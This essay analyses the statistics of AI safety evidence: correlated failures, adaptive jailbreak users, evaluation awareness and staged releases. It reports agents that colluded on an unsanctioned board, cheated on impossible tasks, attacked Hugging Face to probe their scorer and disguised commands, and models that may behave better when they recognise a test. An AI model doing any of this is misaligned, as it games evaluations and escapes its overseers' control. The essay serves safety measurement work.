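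Evidence about a language model goes out of date quickly, but the developer can also replace it quickly. ChatGPT completes 3 million conversations in about half an hour, while Waymo would need more than a year to repeat its mileage for a new version. Kaplan proposes retesting by sampling the unchanged model twice to see how much the results differ by chance, then testing the changed model and reporting the largest difference the test could have missed.

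Kaplan's test reliably detects shifts of a few percentage points. That is enough for a behavior that appears in 5 percent of answers, but a harm could rise from one in a million to one in 10,000 without visibly changing the result. For harms that rare, the developer has to grade large samples of real conversations after every change. Retesting can solve this problem only for a developer that records all its changes and has a good enough grader. Outside researchers also need the developer to announce the changes.

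### One cause, many failures

The rule of three treats every conversation as a separate piece of evidence. Conversations that share a customer, a prompt template or a software fault tend to succeed or fail together. Statisticians measure this with a correlation $\rho$, which is 0 if conversations in a group are no more alike than conversations in different groups, and 1 if the whole group always has the same outcome. If each outcome has variance $\sigma^2$, the number of failures in a group of $m$ conversations has variance

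$$m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2 = m\sigma^2\,[1+(m-1)\rho].$$

The part in brackets is the design effect. Dividing the number of conversations by it gives the number of independent conversations that would carry the same information.

With groups of 100 and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 10.9. A test of 3 million conversations then gives only as much information as about 275,000 independent ones, and if it finds no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 in 92,000 instead of one in a million. The developer can get back to one in a million by testing 32.7 million conversations in total, or about six hours of ChatGPT traffic, as long as the added conversations come from new groups. If they come from the same 30,000 groups, the effective sample never exceeds 300,000 (30,000/0.1).

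A test without failures doesn't show how correlated failures are, so the tester has to estimate this some other way. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that doubts about whether tests are independent eventually undermine confidence in a failure bound, even if the system never fails. Suppose an assessor thinks a system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and sees a 10 percent chance that the tests are so alike that an unsafe system would pass them all. The assessor's confidence that the system is safe cannot rise above 0.5/(0.5 + 0.05), or 91 percent, however many tests it passes.

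Test designers often count related trials as if they were independent. Kaplan asks each question in six wordings and avoids this error by treating the six as one group, but cites a finding that typical language-model evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60 percent too small. A tester would need roughly three to six times as many independent trials to reach the reported precision.

An extreme example came in July 2026, when OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in a hacking test and meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face. Two faults in the setup explain much of this. OpenAI had unintentionally given many agents impossible tasks, so they looked for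 ways to cheat. All the agents also installed software through one shared repository, where they could see one another's activity and leave messages. One agent gave out about a tenth of the board's assignments while it was active.

If OpenAI launched 30,000 agents, treating the 700 attackers as independent failures would give a rate of 2.3 percent, with a 95% interval from about 2.2 to 2.5 percent. That interval would be almost meaningless, because the next test might have no attackers if OpenAI separated the agents, or thousands if it didn't. For estimating how often such attacks happen, the 700 are closer to one failure. With one event, the 95% interval for the expected number of events in a similar test runs from about 0.03 to 5.6. The share of board users who attacked, 58 percent, is no better as a failure rate, because it leaves out the agents that never found the board.

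Cars also share faults, as Waymo's construction-zone incidents showed, but one Waymo's mistake does not spread to other cars. Agents that can communicate may spread mistakes to one another and so fail in much larger batches.

On the other hand, a shared cause is easier to fix than 700 unrelated ones. OpenAI could repair the impossible tasks and isolate the agents properly. Developers should report how many separate causes there were as well as how many failures, and use the number of causes to estimate how often a new kind of failure appears.

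Monitoring can stop a batch before it grows if the records are accurate. METR found that agents had disguised some of their commands in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, although all the disguises it saw were small-scale.

### Users who look for failures

Most road users have no reason to search for a maneuver that makes a Waymo crash, and anyone who did would have to test each attempt in person, on one car at a time. People who want a chatbot to break its rules can try thousands of wordings from home and post the one that works.

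The failure rate can rise even though the model has not changed. Suppose a developer has correctly measured one harmful reply per million conversations, which is 900 a week for a service with 900 million conversations a week. Someone then posts a prompt that gets a harmful reply nine times in ten, and 10,000 people each try it once over the next week. That adds 9,000 harmful replies and raises the overall rate to 11 per million.

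Forecasts do not solve this. Jones and colleagues note that data from a beta test can partly correct for differences between test queries and real ones, but not for changes over time.

A developer can limit the harm by responding quickly. If people try the new wording at a steady pace and the developer finds and blocks it within a day, there will be about 1,300 harmful replies instead of 9,000. When users adapt, the time a developer takes to find and close a weakness is therefore as informative as the failure rate.

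Monitoring comes too late when an AI gives out instructions for a weapon, because an attacker's first success could lead to disaster. An average failure rate is also misleading here, since attackers can keep trying. A more useful claim would state how much skilled effort failed to break the safeguards, such as 500 hours of work by an expert team. That evidence also becomes outdated as attackers share methods and get better tools.

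### Tests that a model recognizes

The most troubling difference from cars is evaluation awareness, meaning that a model can recognize when it is being tested. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognizing a test, mentioning it and acting on it. The evidence that models recognize tests is strong, but the evidence that this changes their behavior is much weaker.

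*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to tell 413 transcripts of tests from 333 of real use. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family. The scores measure how well models can tell tests from real use when asked, not how often they consider the question without prompting.

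Researchers can also search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being in a test. The evaluation company Apollo Research found such remarks in up to a third of its scheming tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, according to Li and colleagues. Rates like this depend on the test as well as the model, so comparing different models gives weak evidence of a trend.

Following one model through training is better evidence. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20 to 80 percent over its training. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* compares two versions of an open model that differ only in that one had about three more weeks of reinforcement learning, and finds that the extra training roughly doubled the rate.

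A model can also recognize a test without mentioning it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) could distinguish test prompts from real conversations by reading the internal activity of six open models. Yet at least 93.9 percent of each model's answers to test prompts showed no sign of awareness, and prompts with a stronger internal signal were hardly more likely to produce a remark about being tested. A developer that discards only the transcripts that mention a test will probably keep many in which the model recognized one.

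The evidence on whether models behave differently when they suspect a test is mixed. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* reports that Anthropic suppressed features inside Sonnet 4.5 associated with fake or suspicious content, and the model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* cites a finding by Goodfire, an AI research company, and the UK AI Security Institute that remarks about being in a test inflate measured safety in newer open models. However, suppressing a feature for suspicious content might also make a model less wary of suspicious requests, so reduced test awareness may not fully explain Anthropic's result.

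Other studies find weaker or less consistent effects. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) finds that test awareness changes how often models comply with harmful requests, but the size and direction of the change differ between models. Kaplan cites 2026 work in which a model saying it was being tested had little effect on its behavior. In Kaplan's own experiments, the questions that looked most like tests revealed just as much harmful change as the others.

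Knowing that they are being evaluated does not always make AI agents behave better either. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew that an automated program would score them, and METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked.

These results make a record with no failures hard to interpret, though they do not show that models systematically hide bad behavior. In the worst case, a model always behaves well when it recognizes a test, so only the unrecognized tests provide evidence. If it recognizes 80 percent of 3 million tests, the clean record supports an upper bound on the failure rate of 1 in 200,000 instead of 1 in 1 million. If it recognizes 99.9 percent, the bound is 1 in 1,000. The developer usually doesn't know the percentage. According to Heidari and colleagues, one outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the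 model mentioned being in a test too often.

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and ran the pollution controls fully only during those tests. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on the road. AI systems can also detect tests, and developers can similarly check test results against real use.

They can also make the tests more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes taking tasks from real use and running them in a test environment. A model may still recognize some of these tasks as tests, because nobody yet gives models such high-stakes work. The study argues that the results would still be representative, because a model given this work in real use would probably suspect a test too. That is reasonable when the real and test tasks match, but the suspicion could fade once such work became routine.

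Comparison with real use, including replayed conversations, works for common behaviors. It does not work for a model that misbehaves only in rare situations where it could do serious harm, because real use contains too few such situations and the model may recognize when a situation is simulated.

### Releasing a model in stages

Retesting and monitoring leave real users exposed while the developer learns about new failures. A developer can limit the damage by bootstrapping, or releasing first to a small group of users. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) summarizes a version for cars that ties each stage of a release to a cautious estimate of the chance of avoiding failures over a set future period.

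Suppose a new model gives one harmful reply per 100,000 conversations. Releasing it to everyone at once would produce about 9,000 harmful replies in the first week, assuming 900 million conversations that week. A first stage limited to a million conversations would produce about 10, with less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of none. A developer with a good grader would almost certainly find the problem in that stage, after far fewer harmful replies.

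If the first stage has no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 per million, so a second stage of 10 million conversations should produce at most about 30 harmful replies. The developer can stop as soon as the count is higher than expected.

Small stages provide much less evidence about failures that need time or scale to appear. Attackers may not find a weakness in the first week, and early users may not include any attackers. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of a board that hundreds of agents used, so a trial with ten agents might never have produced it.

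Every new version also has to start again from a small stage unless the developer can justify confidence that it is no worse than the old one. For cars, Zhao and colleagues' method can use partial knowledge of how the failure rates before and after a change compare. Such knowledge is hard to get for a language model because, according to work that Kaplan cites, even training on harmless data can weaken its safety training.

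If a single case of a harm would be unacceptable, no release stage is small enough to test for it safely. The developer then has to limit what the model can do, for instance by withholding the tools or permissions the harm requires, and rely on evidence that those limits hold even if the model's behavior changes.
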